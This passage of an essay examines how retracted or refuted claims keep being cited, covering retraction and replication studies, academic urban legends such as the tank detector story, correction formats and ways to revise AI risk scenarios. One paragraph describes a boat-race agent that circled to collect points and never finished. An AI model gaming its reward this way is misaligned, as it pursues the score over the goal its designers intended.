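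Whether citations appear to fall after a retraction can depend on the comparison used. Two teams studied similar sets of retracted biomedical papers, each with a comparison group. Neale and colleagues found no significant decline in citations after retraction, while Furman, Jensen and Murray (2012), in *Governing knowledge in the scientific community*, found a severe one. Jeffrey Furman explained the difference in a comment on a Scholarly Kitchen post (2012). He said the retracted papers had been cited more often than their controls before retraction, but Neale's team compared the two groups only afterward, when a steep fall had brought the retracted papers down to about the same level as the controls.

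Suppose a paper gets 20 citations a year until its retraction and 7 a year afterwards, while its controls get 8 a year throughout. The paper's citation rate fell by 65% while the controls' rate did not change, but comparing only the rates after the retraction, 7 and 8, would suggest that the retraction had almost no effect.

Coupé and Reed (2022), in *Do Negative Replications Affect Citations?*, avoided this problem by matching papers on their citations year by year. In one of their examples, the disputed paper has 2, 5 and 8 citations in the three years before the replication. One possible control has 1, 4 and 10, and another has 2, 6 and 7. All three papers have 15 citations in total. Coupé and Reed added up the yearly differences, ignoring their signs:

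|1 − 2| + |4 − 5| + |10 − 8| = 4 for the first control,

|2 − 2| + |6 − 5| + |7 − 8| = 2 for the second.

They then set a limit that rose with the number of citations. Their middle rule allowed a difference of about 10%, which gives a limit of 2 for a paper with 15 citations, so the second control qualifies and the first does not.

They began with 204 replicated studies in economics and about 112,000 possible controls. The replicators had declared 111 of the studies refuted and 41 confirmed, and the other results were mixed or unclear. The estimated effect of a refutation is

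(refuted studies − their controls) − (other replicated studies − their controls),

where each term is the average number of citations in a year. The second bracket removes any effect of simply being replicated, which might attract attention whatever the result.

Coupé and Reed found no sign that refuted studies lost citations. In their preferred analysis, the estimates ranged from 0.4 fewer citations a year to 1.7 more, and the only significant one was positive. But famous papers are hard to match closely. The closest matches covered only 74 of the 204 studies, and about half of those had six citations or fewer when the replication appeared, compared with a median of 23 for the full set. The result therefore applies mainly to papers with few citations.

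In an earlier version of the paper, Coupé and Reed (2021) considered why refuted studies keep their citations. They doubted that scholars were unaware of the replications, because replicated studies gained up to two more citations a year than their controls. In the later version they acknowledged that replicators may have picked studies that were about to become more popular anyway, which weakens this argument. Their other explanations were that the replications did not persuade people, and that scholars often cite a paper for reasons unrelated to whether it is right.

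### What retraction does differently

Furman and colleagues studied 677 retractions from 1972 to 2006 and used the articles published just before and after each retracted one as controls. Citations fell by half in the first year after a retraction and by 65% on average over the whole period, far more than in any of the replication studies.

In *Does Science Self-Correct?*, Clancy suggests some reasons for the difference. A retraction is relatively unambiguous, whereas scientists still argue about what counts as a failed replication. Retractions are also rare, and they tend to come within about two years, before many people have built on the work. A failed replication may come after a research programme has grown up around the result. Journals also choose the worst papers to retract, so the retraction itself may account for only part of the drop in citations.

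Retraction also affects other articles on the same topic. In *Retractions*, Azoulay, Furman and colleagues (2014) followed about 60,000 articles related to 1,104 retracted ones. Citations to the related articles fell by 5% to 10% relative to controls from the same journals, and both new research and government funding in the affected fields declined. Retractions due to plagiarism or a publisher's mistake, which don't make the findings false, had no broad effect on the field.

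Some of this loss may be a reasonable response to learning that a line of research is less promising than it looked. But neighbouring papers lost more citations when the retracted paper was fraudulent than when it contained an honest mistake, even when the retracted results were equally worthless. Scientists in industry, who have less reason to worry about academic reputation, also reacted less than those in universities. Azoulay and colleagues therefore suspect that some researchers were avoiding embarrassment. Drexler had complained of a similar reaction to grey goo.

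A retraction can also reduce citations to an author's other papers, depending on who reports the error. In a 2013 study that Clancy describes, an author's earlier papers lost about 10% of their citations within a few years of a retraction if someone else had reported the problem, but had no detectable loss if the author had reported it. A 2019 follow-up found that the most eminent authors lost almost no citations in either case. Scenario writers may likewise have less to fear from admitting a mistake than they think, although researchers who report their own errors may have had better reputations to begin with.

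Journals can't retract blog posts or films, so critics of the molecular machines and of *Slaughterbots* could only publish rebuttals. The fisheries papers are therefore probably a better guide to what happened after those rebuttals. Among the AI stories, Colonel Hamilton's correction of the rogue drone story came closest to a retraction.

### Who still cites retracted work?

A 65% drop still leaves many citations. In *On the shoulders of fallen giants*, Woo and Walsh (2024) examined 2,123 retracted articles and found that about 38% of their citations came after the retraction. They then searched the text around 4,777 of these late citations and found "retraction" or a related word in only 83 (1.74%). An author can reject a paper without using that word, so Woo and Walsh also read 20 randomly chosen passages citing papers that had been retracted at least two years earlier for serious reasons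 such as faked data. They found no criticism of the cited paper in any of the passages.

Furman and colleagues had been more optimistic after looking at later citations of 20 retracted papers. By Clancy's account, they found that most citing authors either seemed to know about the retraction or were not relying on the findings. John Budd and colleagues checked 144 papers that cited articles retracted in 2005, and only eight acknowledged the retraction. Both results can be true if many authors cite retracted work only in passing, to show that a topic exists. Such a citation does little harm to the author's own argument, but it makes the retracted paper look respectable to later readers.

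Woo and Walsh tested whether outsiders to a field were responsible for citations made after a retraction. They measured the distance between two papers by comparing their wording, and found that these citations came more often from distant fields. The effect was small, with an increase of one standard deviation in distance raising the chance that a citation came after the retraction by 1.1 percentage points. It was larger for articles in the most prestigious journals, at about 1.9 points compared with 0.8 for the rest. Woo and Walsh think people writing about an unfamiliar subject use a journal's reputation as a shortcut and may not read the paper. They cite an older study that followed misprints from one reference list to the next and estimated that authors copy 70% to 90% of their references from other papers.

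### How a citation changes the claim

Copied references help explain how a claim can become better established without new evidence. In 2009 the neurologist Steven Greenberg mapped citations for the theory that a protein called beta amyloid is involved in inclusion body myositis, a muscle disease. According to Hardwicke and colleagues' summary, he found that authors cited the theory heavily and ignored several studies that contradicted it. A newcomer who counted references would have thought the question settled.

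Papers that dispute a claim can end up being cited in support of it. Kåre Letrud and Sigbjørn Hernes (2019) examined 613 articles that cited one of three papers disputing the Hawthorne effect, the idea that people work harder because someone is studying them. Of these articles, 468 (76%) affirmed the effect and only 40 rejected it. That 76% is far higher than the 8% rate of misread rebuttals in fisheries science. The Hawthorne effect is well known, so many authors may have wanted a reference for it and picked a paper with the words in its title.

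Ole Bjørn Rekdal (2014) called such claims academic urban legends. His main example was the story that people overrate the iron in spinach because a scientist misplaced a decimal point. Academics had repeated the story in paper after paper, often as a warning to check sources, without checking whether it had happened. Gwern collected the many versions of the tank detector story by hand and showed that it has a similar history.

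Language models may now pass on refuted findings as well. In a 2025 study, Mike Thelwall and colleagues asked GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, to assess 217 retracted or seriously questioned papers 30 times each. None of the 6,510 assessments mentioned the retractions or the errors. This result is weak evidence about the models of late 2026, especially when they can search the web. Woo and Walsh worry instead that chatbots invent references, which authors then copy from one another.

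### Where false claims die quickly

Some fields drop false claims quickly. Von Hippel's *When Does Science Self-Correct?* gives the example of Wilhelm Ostwald, a leading German chemist who announced in 1900 that he had made ammonia from the nitrogen in air. He offered the process to the chemical company BASF for a million marks. Carl Bosch, a junior chemist there, could get only a few drops, and he traced the nitrogen to a contaminant in the iron Ostwald had used. Ostwald withdrew his patent application.

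Von Hippel argues that chemists corrected the error because BASF needed a process that worked. Psychologists and economists rarely face such a direct test, and when a result fails they can usually blame the circumstances. The argument has limits, since medicine has plenty of practical tests and is still slow to change. Hardwicke and colleagues point to earlier research showing that scientists kept citing observational findings favourably after randomised trials had strongly contradicted them.

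AI companies had a practical reason to test the pathogen scenario. The nanotechnology scenario gave nobody a similar reason, because nobody has been trying to sell a factory that makes diamondoid bacteria. If von Hippel is right, we should expect people to correct the pathogen scenario faster than the nanotechnology one, and a citation study could test this.

### How to count mentions of an AI scenario

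Branch's study is the best model for such a project. He took a work with a disputed, dated forecast, collected the papers that cited it, and recorded which part each one used. His method is harder to apply to AI scenarios, partly because the date of the rebuttal is often unclear or too early.

| Scenario | First version to count from | Main rebuttal | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paperclip maximizer | 2003 | No single one | People dispute its lesson more than its facts |
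| *Slaughterbots* | November 2017 | December 2017 | One month of earlier mentions |
| Diamondoid bacteria | September 2021 | 2023 | Older versions exist under other names |
| Chatbot-assisted pathogens | June 2023 | January 2024 | Later studies strengthened some of the premises |
| *AI 2027* | April 2025 | June 2025 | The forecasts moved in both directions as events unfolded |

Coupé and Reed required at least two years of citations before the replication. Of the scenarios with a clear rebuttal, only the one about molecular machines comes close to that standard. A researcher should therefore start from an archive rather than the famous cases, for example every catastrophe story that appeared in papers or on the main AI safety forums before 2022. This would also include scenarios that people have since forgotten.

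Ideally, researchers would compare each disputed scenario with an unrebutted one that had similar yearly mentions. Good matches may be scarce, because a scenario that becomes famous nearly always attracts critics. Researchers could instead use scenarios that critics rebutted later as controls for the years before those rebuttals. They could also compare parts of the same work. Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* contains many arguments besides the molecular machines, so a researcher could check whether the share of citing texts that mention the machines fell after titotal's critique. This accounts for changes in the essay's popularity, but not for a general decline in interest in nanotechnology.

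Controls are essential here because interest in AI has grown so much. Suppose people mention a scenario 40 times in the year before the rebuttal and 60 times in the year after, while mentions of its controls rise from 40 to 120. The raw count suggests that the rebuttal made the scenario more popular. Relative to the controls, the change is

(60/40) / (120/40) = 0.5,

so people mentioned it half as often as they would have if it had kept pace.

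For each mention, a coder would record whether the writer uses the scenario as a forecast, an existence proof or a teaching example, and whether they accept, qualify or reject the disputed premise. The coder would also record whether the writer mentions the rebuttal, answers it, or presents it as support. Mentions by the scenario's author need a separate count because Worm and his co-authors behaved so differently from everyone else.

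Two people should code every mention independently, without seeing its date. In Hardwicke's study, the second coder checked the first one's classifications and they changed 5% of them, which probably understates how often two independent readers would disagree. Simple agreement can also flatter the coders. If 80% of mentions are uncritical, two people assigning labels at random in those proportions would agree 68% of the time. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure, corrects for this:

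κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Agreement of 90% would then give a kappa of (0.90 − 0.68)/(1 − 0.68), or about 0.69, where 1 is perfect.

The study would need about 290 mentions from before the rebuttal and 290 from after to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the share of uncritical mentions from 80% to 70%. It could need many more if a few prolific forum users wrote many of them, because mentions by the same person aren't independent.

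Citation databases cover academic papers, but people discuss AI scenarios mostly in blog posts, podcasts, lectures and films. A researcher would need transcripts of the recordings, and archived copies of web pages in case someone had edited them. Searching for a scenario's name would miss some retellings, because Yudkowsky renamed his diamondoid bacteria and many people retell a scenario without naming it. A language model could look for paraphrases, provided that people check a random sample of what it rejects as well as what it finds.

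In a simple count, a forum comment that twenty people read and Harari's appearance on *The Daily Show* would each be one mention. Weighting by audience would fix that, but a handful of broadcasts could then determine the result, so the researcher should report both the weighted and unweighted counts. Neither would include private briefings for officials, which may matter more than anything on a forum.

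## Ways to retire, update or caveat a scenario

People go on citing refuted claims, and a writer who learns a favourite example is false may be tempted to keep using it with a warning. Fraser (1998) saw little harm in this and ended his version of the tank detector story by admitting it might never have happened. He still called it "a perfect illustration" of the biggest problem with neural networks, which is that nobody can tell what a trained network has really learned.

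This view has some merit, because a fable's lesson doesn't depend on whether the events happened, and an invented example can be simpler than a real one. In one real case, journalists reported that a network for detecting skin cancer had come to rely on the rulers in some photographs, because doctors measure the spots that worry them. Gwern points out that this may not matter in practice, since doctors will presumably go on measuring those spots. A well-known fable can also help people recognise a mistake. Thomas Dietterich knew the story, but his network still learned to identify insects by the bubbles around them. When he found out, he wrote that he had made "the oldest mistake in the book (even if it was apocryphal)".

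Gwern thinks people should use real cases instead of the tank legend. A legend doesn't show how common or serious a failure is, and researchers who build tools for inspecting networks need real failures to test them on. The tank story may also make listeners complacent by suggesting that AI fails in obvious and slightly comic ways. Gwern worries more about systems that are good at pursuing the wrong goal. One program that earned points for hitting targets in a boat race kept circling to collect points and never finished, a failure that better training data would not have fixed.

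A writer who uses a false example can also lose expert readers. Someone who looks up the tank story, as Jeff Kaufman did, and learns that it is a legend has a reason to doubt the writer's other examples. The people most likely to check are often the specialists the writer most needs to convince. Nobody seems to have measured how many readers writers lose this way.

Fraser's defence works for a story told as a fable. But he described the Pentagon's project as fact and expressed his doubt only in the last paragraph. Now that real cases are easy to find, there is little reason to tell the legend as history. People garble real cases too, so writers need to link to the sources. In 2016 researchers deliberately trained a network to tell wolves from dogs by the snow in the picture, to test whether people would notice the fault. An article a year later presented the fault as an accident.

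### How to word a correction

The standard advice comes from Lewandowsky, Cook and colleagues (2020), in *The Debunking Handbook 2020*. Its 22 authors include Colleen Seifert, who ran the warehouse fire experiments, and Jason Reifler, who helped discover the supposed backfire effect. They recommend four steps:

1. State the truth, if a few clear words will do.
2. Warn readers that a false claim is coming, and mention it once.
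3. Explain why it is false and why people believed it.
4. State the truth again, with an explanation that replaces the false one.

The replacement should explain as much as the original without being more complicated. The correction should also be as prominent as the claim was, so a footnote to a famous story is not enough. Lewandowsky and colleagues suggest leaving a claim alone if hardly anyone has heard it.

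Later experiments suggest that the order of the steps in a correction matters little. Swire-Thompson, Cook and colleagues (2021), in *Correction format has a limited role when debunking misinformation*, report four experiments. In the first, 588 Americans read misleading claims about climate change. On a five-point scale of accurate beliefs, people averaged 3.54 if the correction began with the myth, 3.64 if it began with the fact, and 3.50 if it gave only facts. These differences were not statistically significant. The myth-first group did worse on one question, about how many climate scientists agree that humans are causing global warming, but the researchers warned that a single question may be unreliable. Swire-Thompson, Butler and Rapp (2025), in *The truth sandwich format does not enhance the correction of misinformation*, tested 1,046 people and found that putting the false claim between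 two statements of fact worked no better than putting the facts after it.

Advisers still disagree about whether to mention the false claim. FrameWorks Institute (2026) warns that refuting a claim repeats it, and that people may mistake familiarity for truth. The experiments mostly favour mentioning it. Zaske (2024) describes one in which 152 students read misinformation and then one of two articles. Those given only the facts kept more misconceptions than those whose article also named and refuted the false claims. In the experiment *COVID-19 myth-busting*, the correction formats did equally well overall, but people who initially believed the myths benefited more from a fact followed by the myth than from the fact alone. These results count against replacing a premise without telling anyone. Someone who remembers the diamondoid bacteria may not realise that a new story about a pandemic was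 meant to replace them.

Correcting people may reduce their trust in whoever corrects them. The Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health summarises two studies in which people put less trust in communicators who corrected claims than in those who confirmed them. Authors who correct their own stories may fare better, since in the citation research, scientists who reported their own errors did not detectably lose citations to their earlier papers.

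### How to mark the old version

Scientific publishers have a detailed standard for marking work that readers should no longer rely on. It is *Communication of Retractions, Removals, and Expressions of Concern (CREC)* (2024), from the National Information Standards Organization (NISO), an American body that sets standards for publishers and libraries. The publisher adds "RETRACTED:" to the title, with a colon to distinguish a withdrawn paper from one whose original title begins with the word "retracted". The old text normally stays online with a watermark and the retraction date. A separate notice, free to read, gives the reason where possible, and the notice and the paper link to each other.

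NISO advises against retracting only part of a paper, because readers can't tell which parts are still reliable. This advice is hard to apply to scenarios, since most repairs change one premise and keep the rest of the story. Scenario writers could instead copy another option journals have, retracting the whole paper and publishing a corrected version with its own identifier and a link to the old one.

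There is less evidence that labels change what people do. Er-Reguyeg, Boudry and Mouriaux (2024), in *Characteristics of retracted articles in ophthalmology*, followed 151 retracted articles about eye diseases. Not counting the first year after retraction, the median article received one further citation, whether or not its title mentioned the retraction. With so few citations, a modest effect would be hard to detect. However, Google Scholar and Web of Science were more likely to mark an article as retracted if the publisher had said so in the title.

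Telling people directly did not clearly help either. DeVito, Cunningham and Goldacre, in *Notifying Authors That They Have Cited a Retracted Article*, randomly divided 15,921 retracted articles into two groups and emailed authors who had cited articles in one group. Of the 15,667 authors who answered a survey question, 80.6% had not known about any of the retractions. Yet a year later the two groups of articles had similar rates of new citations, possibly because the emails went to people who had already cited an article, while many new citations come from people who have not cited it before.

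How soon a notice appears may matter more than whether it is a retraction or something milder. Retraction Watch's *Black marks on published papers don’t change citation rates, new study finds* describes a 2026 analysis of 172 papers written by one nutrition researcher. Retractions and milder notices had little effect on citations, but they had appeared an average of five years after publication. The retractions that Furman and colleagues found so effective mostly came much sooner. The 2026 results may also not generalize to other researchers' papers.

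### Eight practices compared

Scenario writers have more options than journals do, because they can also change a forecast or tell a different story.

| Practice | How it works | Evidence | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withdraw the example and supply another | Gives readers something true to recall | Many experiments on corrections | The new example may support a weaker conclusion |
| Put a caveat at the start | Tells readers how to take the story | Mixed experiments on warnings | People drop it when they retell the story |
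| Keep a dated change log | Shows what changed, when and why | Individual cases | Few readers look at it |
| Rename the scenario | Removes a misleading name | Individual cases | It separates the story from its rebuttals |
| Update forecasts on a schedule | Makes revision routine | Mainly *AI 2027* | A new definition can look like a new forecast |
| Pay for errors | Gives critics a reason to check | The *AI 2027* bounty | The author usually decides what counts as an error |
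| Offer several scenarios | Reduces dependence on one story | Experiments on causes people overlook | The stories may share a premise |
| State what would retire the scenario | Commits the author before the result is known | Similar rules at AI companies | The author may choose a test that nobody will run |

Caveats are the cheapest of these, but they don't last. Lewandowsky and colleagues say that warning people they may be misinformed can make them rely less on false claims later. But they also cite a 2019 study by Stanley, Yang and Marsh, subtitled "Qualifying language does not influence later truth judgments". Retelling makes the problem worse, as it did with the tank story. If four out of five people who retell a story keep its caveat, the chance that it survives five retellings is

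0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33.

A caveat therefore belongs in the same sentence as the disputed premise, where it is harder to leave out than in a foreword.

Change logs are mostly useful to critics and journalists. Examples include AI in Context's list for the Sable story and the *AI 2027* team's record of past forecasts.

Renaming a scenario helps when the name is misleading. But changing "diamondoid bacteria" to "covalently bonded" bacteria kept the same machines, so it left the disputed chemistry unresolved and made the old objections harder to find. Journals avoid this problem by keeping a retracted paper's title and adding "RETRACTED:" to it.

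Scheduling updates in advance makes it easier for forecasters to change their minds, because a scheduled update doesn't look like an admission of defeat. A fixed date also stops them from waiting for flattering news before they update. When they change a definition, as the *AI 2027* team did in August 2026, they should publish one forecast under both definitions.

The *AI 2027* bounty cost little, though titotal might have read the code anyway. Bounties suit questions with a definite answer, such as whether a program contains a bug. For a disputed claim about chemistry, the two sides would first need to agree on a judge.

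Writers who offer several scenarios, as Critch and Tsimerman do, can list the premises of each so that readers can see how many scenarios a rebuttal affects.

### One scenario rewritten

Suppose someone published this invented scenario.

> **Original.** An army fits its drones with a network that recognises enemy tanks. The network passes every test, but like the one the Pentagon tried in the 1980s, it has learned to recognise cloudy weather instead. On the first overcast day of a border crisis, the drones destroy a column of buses, and the two countries go to war.

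The Pentagon's failure is there to persuade readers that such a mistake could get past an army's tests. A correction that follows the handbook's four steps might read:

> **Correction.** Networks sometimes learn accidental features of the pictures used to train them. An earlier version of this story gave a false example, a Pentagon tank detector that recognised only the weather. Nobody has found a record of that failure. The example probably began as a question Edward Fredkin asked at a talk in the 1960s, which people later retold as a finding. A documented case is Thomas Dietterich's insect classifier, which relied on bubbles in the alcohol around the insects.

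The author now has to rebuild the scenario, which is harder than replacing the tanks with insects. Dietterich's team discovered the mistake with a map showing which parts of each picture the network relied on. The real case therefore shows that such mistakes happen, but it gives no reason to think an army would miss one, so the author has to explain in the new version how that could happen.

In the replacement scenario, an army trains a network on photographs of tanks taken at one base and of civilian vehicles taken at another. The network learns to tell the bases apart, much as Dietterich's network learned to detect bubbles. A standard check would reveal this, but the army skips it because a border crisis with a neighboring country has begun. Drones using the network destroy a column of buses, and the two countries go to war.

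The label tells readers what changed and what the story now depends on.

> **REVISED, 1 December 2026.** This version replaces "RETRACTED: The Cloudy Day", which remains online. The old version relied on a Pentagon test that probably never happened. The new one assumes that an army would use a network without checking what it had learned. Critics think ordinary checks would catch a network that had learned the wrong thing. The author will review this premise in December 2027 and withdraw the story if independent audits make the premise improbable.

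The revised story is less impressive because it no longer has a precedent and now depends on a premise that a military engineer could dispute. Honest corrections will often weaken a scenario in this way, because the false detail was part of what made it persuasive.

### Can an author go on repairing forever?

Barnett and colleagues' complaint about unfalsifiable stories also applies to revised scenarios. An author who replaces a failed premise will choose one that fits everything already known, so the fit is not evidence for the new premise. After enough revisions, readers may conclude that nothing could make the author abandon the scenario.

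To answer this, the author can say in advance what would count against the new premise. Suppose the author of the drone story gives a 50% chance to the premise that armies use networks without checking them properly. Auditors then examine a sample of military systems. If the premise is true, they have an 80% chance of finding an unchecked network with a serious fault, and if it is false, a 10% chance. If they find none, the probability that the premise is true becomes

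(0.5 × 0.2) / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.9) ≈ 0.18,

or about 18%. An author who had promised to withdraw the story below 20% would have to do so. The numbers are invented, and real authors would argue about them, but it is better to have that argument before the audit than after it.

The promise should also cover the general conclusion. If the author's estimate of the danger would not change at all if the scenario failed, the scenario was only an illustration, and the author should direct critics to the argument that supports the estimate. If the estimate would fall, the author can say by how much. Otherwise, many scenarios could fail without anyone having to explain why the conclusion hadn't changed.

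### Can an author give up too soon?

In the audit example, a true premise has a 20% chance of failing the test, so authors who always withdraw a premise after a good rebuttal will sometimes withdraw one that was right. The objection about protein folding, for example, stopped being convincing after AlphaFold 2. Someone who withdrew the pathogen scenario after the null results of 2024 would have had reason to reconsider after the written tests of 2026, but not after the laboratory trial.

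Journals can warn readers that a paper may have a problem by publishing an *expression of concern*, which is milder than a retraction and leaves the paper's title unchanged. Editors can later replace the notice with a correction or retraction, update it if the concern is mistaken, or leave it in place if nobody can settle the matter. A scenario writer could likewise mark a premise as disputed and set a date to review it.

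The writer could set separate thresholds for withdrawing and restoring a premise, so that its label doesn't change after every new study. For example, they could withdraw it when its probability falls below 20% and restore it only when the probability rises above 40%. Dated forecasts don't need these thresholds, because a forecaster can publish the new probability.

How soon a writer should recheck a rebutted scenario depends on the kind of rebuttal. Better hardware could make "No present-day navigation computer could run Tiller" out of date within a few years, whereas only a newly discovered document could revive the story of the Pentagon's tank test, which is a claim about the past.
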